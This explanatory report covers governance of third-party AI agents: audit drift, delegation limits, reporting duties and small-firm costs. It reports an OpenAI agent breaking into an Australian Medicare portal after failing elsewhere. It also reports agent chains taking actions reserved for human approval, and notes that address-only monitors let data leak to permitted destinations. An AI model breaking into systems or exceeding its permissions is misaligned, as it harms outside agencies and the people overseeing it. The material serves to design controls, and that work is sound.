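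A bank can deal with much of this now by measuring the accuracy of answers as well as uptime. If an agent gets 1% of its answers wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. At five minutes per answer, checking the sample takes 25 hours, which is practical once a month for a service that handles 5,000 queries a day. If the agent gets only one in 1,000 answers wrong, the bank must check about 3,000 answers to have the same chance of finding a mistake, which takes 250 hours. Rare mistakes are easier to find by testing the agent on deliberately difficult invented cases, such as two borrowers with the same name and birthday.

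Repairs are different too. The DFSA's paper distinguishes restoring a service from regaining confidence in its data and transaction records. After a month of wrongly refused loans, the bank has to find the affected borrowers rather than restart a crashed system.

### The same contract and a different model

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long an audit of a language model stays accurate. A fictional venture fund asked a model whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. Facchini ran the test three times between September 2025 and October 2026, on models from five providers, with a total of 248,400 calls.

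Only one of the four models in the first round, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available by the same route a year later. In 2025 it had offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. In 2026, with the same model name and the same questions, the gap was €12,966.

When newer models replaced older ones, the bias remained but its size and form changed. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders more often than others, by about 7 percentage points. Its successor widened that gap to more than 33 points, but the amounts it offered to the elite and other founders it funded differed less than before. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have concluded that the bias was fading.

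Customers have little contractual protection against such changes. Facchini found that notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, the providers gave three months instead of the promised six, though OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. The contracts gave customers a right to leave, but none promised a stable model.

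The study is stronger evidence that behaviour changed than of why it changed. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model, but the documents don't show that this explains the study's results.

For announced changes, *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends treating every move to a new model as a new product release, with fresh tests. To catch unannounced ones, the credit-data company would have to repeat its fixed set of test cases every week or so. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer can't alter it, but then it would have to maintain an ageing model itself.

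Tests of an old model have some value for its replacement. When Facchini tested six models on six different pitches, the preference for elite universities appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations. A firm that found a bias in last year's model therefore has a good idea what to look for in this year's, but it has to measure the bias again.

### Limits that work faster than people

Suppose an agent starts entering 500 wrong repayment dates an hour at 11 p.m., and staff notice at 8 a.m. By then it has changed 4,500 schedules. If the bank's loan system accepts no more than 100 changes a night without an employee's approval, the agent can alter only 100 schedules before someone has to approve more, regardless of how fast it works or when staff notice the error.

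A 30-day notice period is too slow to control an AI agent, and even a five-minute stop order takes effect only after somebody gives it. When an agent can take actions as well as answer questions, the main control has to be a limit set in advance.

Researchers have proposed ways to build such limits into the permissions that agents pass to one another. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a named owner lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a kind of contract, which can require approval from several people or limit the number of agents in a chain. If the limit were three agents, a request to a fourth would fail.

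*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reports a test of narrow permissions in a simulated system with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed on their own access keys, an attacker who took over a helper could perform all 8,100. When a central program instead gave each helper permission only for its own sub-task, the attacker could perform an average of 1.5 actions across 2,000 trials. But listing the exact actions a task needs is presumably easier in a simulation than in an office.

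That list is hard to draw up in a real company. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) argues that no organisation rewrites its access rules for each job, so agents on shared systems normally have wider permissions than their assignments require. Even without an attacker, such an agent can do something that the software allows but nobody asked for.

Narrow permissions also can't stop every leak. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if a monitor ignores the content and quantity of data, it can't prevent leaks to a destination the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can observe. Suppose the servicing company's agent may send queries to the credit-data company. A monitor that checks only the address would let through a borrower's whole loan file as well as her name and date of birth. To catch the loan file, a person or another program has to read the message.

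### Conditions that disappear down the chain

An agent can also exceed its authority because a condition got lost when another agent passed on the task. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 600 office tasks. Each task combined work the agents could do immediately with actions the user had reserved for later approval. In one, the agents had to check supplier payments and prepare a batch without sending any money. The tools for sending it were available throughout, and nobody tried to trick the agents.

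| How the agents shared the work | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
|---|---|
| One agent did everything | 0.4% |
| Agents worked as equals | 0.7% |
| One level of supervising agents | 2.7% |
| Three levels of supervising agents | 19.8% |

Going from one level to three raised the share of completed tasks by only 4.6 percentage points. The first hand-over, when the lead agent restated the task for the others, accounted for more than 70% of the lost conditions.

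Mixed teams did worst. In the hierarchies, teams made up entirely of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks on average. When Sol led cheaper helpers, the rate was 24.9%. A buyer that had tested only the lead model would have badly underestimated how often the team took reserved actions.

Xu and colleagues then compared two remedies. Under "Chain", each agent passed its permissions to the next and could narrow but never widen them. This stopped every reserved action, but the agents narrowed the permissions so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary actions, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. Under "Source", a separate program checked each action against the user's original request. It let some reserved actions through, but completion fell by only 1.6 points overall.

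DORA's subcontracting rules resemble Chain, because conditions pass from one contract to the next. For agents, the experiment's results support checking against the source where possible. The bank could do this for any change to its own loan records, since its system receives the request and can compare it with what the bank allows. It couldn't do this when the credit-data company's agent calls another company, because that call never reaches the bank.

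The results may not carry over fully. All the agents ran in one simulated system, so no company had a commercial reason to hide anything. The deeper teams also made more hand-overs and tool calls, so the number of levels may not be the cause. A company can also copy a clause word for word into its next contract, whereas an agent usually rewrites the instructions it passes on. There seem to be no published tests of these controls between agents run by different companies.

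### What finance has and most sectors lack

A supervisor enforces the financial rules and can withdraw a bank's licence, send inspectors, demand incident reports and fine the bank for failing to control a supplier. A furniture maker that relies on external AI agents usually has no such supervisor, so if it skips the checks, perhaps nobody finds out until a customer complains.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation fills part of this gap, since it covers every sector. A firm that hires another company to process personal data needs a written contract with it. The hired company must tell the firm about a data breach without undue delay, and the firm generally has 72 hours to report it to the authorities. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the regulation protects only personal data, so it wouldn't help a furniture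 maker whose agent ordered 4,000 table legs instead of 400.

Other arrangements could replace some of what a financial supervisor does.

| Supervisor's power | Possible substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a licence | A large customer refuses to buy from firms that don't control their agents | No effect on firms that don't need that customer |
| Send inspectors | Independent audits | The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor |
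| Demand incident reports | A shared reporting scheme | Firms can stay silent unless a law obliges them to report |
| Fine the relying firm | An insurer raises its price or refuses cover | No effect on firms that don't buy insurance |

In March 2025 a group of public buyers, with the European Commission's support, published updated model clauses for buying AI, including terms on records, accuracy and human oversight. The clauses are voluntary, and a small buyer may not be able to persuade a large supplier to accept them.

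Insurance can directly address the problem of models changing. In spring 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for legal claims over AI tools that underperform. Armilla assesses the tool first, and the policy pays if the tool later does worse than expected. This gives the insurer a financial reason to measure the tool. But a tool that was mediocre from the start might never trigger a payment.

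Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools in hiring to commission an independent bias audit, whose result they can use for up to a year. Facchini's experiment suggests that a year is too long for a tool built on another company's model. Compulsory audits also need enforcement, which has been weak in New York. In December 2025 the state comptroller's office reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

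### Who has to warn an outsider?

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another agency, and it retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

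OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days after that. The message went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI wasn't supplying the portal, so this was not a breach of outsourcing rules. DORA's supplier rules wouldn't have helped a European bank in the same position either, because they don't require a company that isn't a supplier to tell the bank when its agent breaks in. Australia lacked a rule requiring companies to notify outsiders.

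If OpenAI had been required to warn Services Australia within 24 hours of recording the breach, the agency would have heard by 13 August. That is four weeks earlier than it did, but still up to 55 days after the break-in. A reporting deadline doesn't shorten the time before discovery, so AI companies also have to monitor their agents while the agents are running.

On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It could penalise AI companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The recommendation behind the reporting duty, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with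 deadlines. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, so the strength of the duty will depend on what parliament passes.

The penalties announced under the Australian plan are for AI companies, while DORA puts most of its duties on the firm that relies on a supplier. The plan could therefore get victims warned sooner, but a furniture maker could still connect an unknown agent to its ordering system without anyone checking it.

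### What can a small firm afford?

Suppose a travel agency with twelve employees uses AI agents from five companies, each of which relies on three others. At two working days per company, the first round of checks on all 20 would take 40 days, or nearly a fifth of one employee's working year. The agency would also have to repeat some of the checks whenever a model changed.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, predictable and unimportant tasks, negotiating, monitoring and verifying may cost more than the task is worth. They would exempt such tasks from the procedure. For example, a travel agency shouldn't spend €20 checking a company that charges two cents per currency conversion, unless it plans to use the service thousands of times.

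A small firm can often get more protection by restricting an agent than by investigating its operator. For example, a travel agency could let an agent read hotel prices but not customers' passports, and spend no more than €300 without an employee's approval. Someone could probably set up both limits in an afternoon. The agency might still lose €300, but knowing who developed the AI wouldn't prevent that.

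Restricting an AI agent isn't enough if it needs customers' passports to book a flight, because the travel agency then has to know who will receive them. A trade association could check each supplier once for 500 members, which is probably the only way most of them could afford the checks. But the association's mistakes would affect all of them, so they should keep their own spending limits.

### When paperwork passes for control

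Larger firms can afford to collect documents from AI providers, but may mistake having them for control. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine providers on what they disclosed about their models' versions, changes and safety tests. Seven published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a customer was the one in the safety report, so a firm could collect every report and still not know which model its customers were using.

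Cohere had the highest percentage score, nearly 63%, but its terms prohibited benchmarking. Five other providers had broader restrictions on competing uses that could discourage outside tests. A company that tests models for several banks might count as a competitor, though a bank testing a service it buys hardly would. Individual scores could be slightly off because one researcher did the scoring and the other checked the evidence, but all nine providers lacked any means of verification.

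The technical obstacle can be overcome. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents. A customer who records the code during a test can later confirm that the service is running the same model, though this doesn't prove that the model is good.

Firms still need contracts to settle who pays after a failure. A firm can test whether a document also controls what agents do by asking what happens when somebody ignores it. If the list of approved companies exists only in a contract, the servicing company's agent can call an unlisted company, and the bank may not know until someone reads the log. But the call fails if the software that sends the agent's requests enforces the list. The bank can check this in a few minutes by asking the servicing company to try calling an unlisted company.
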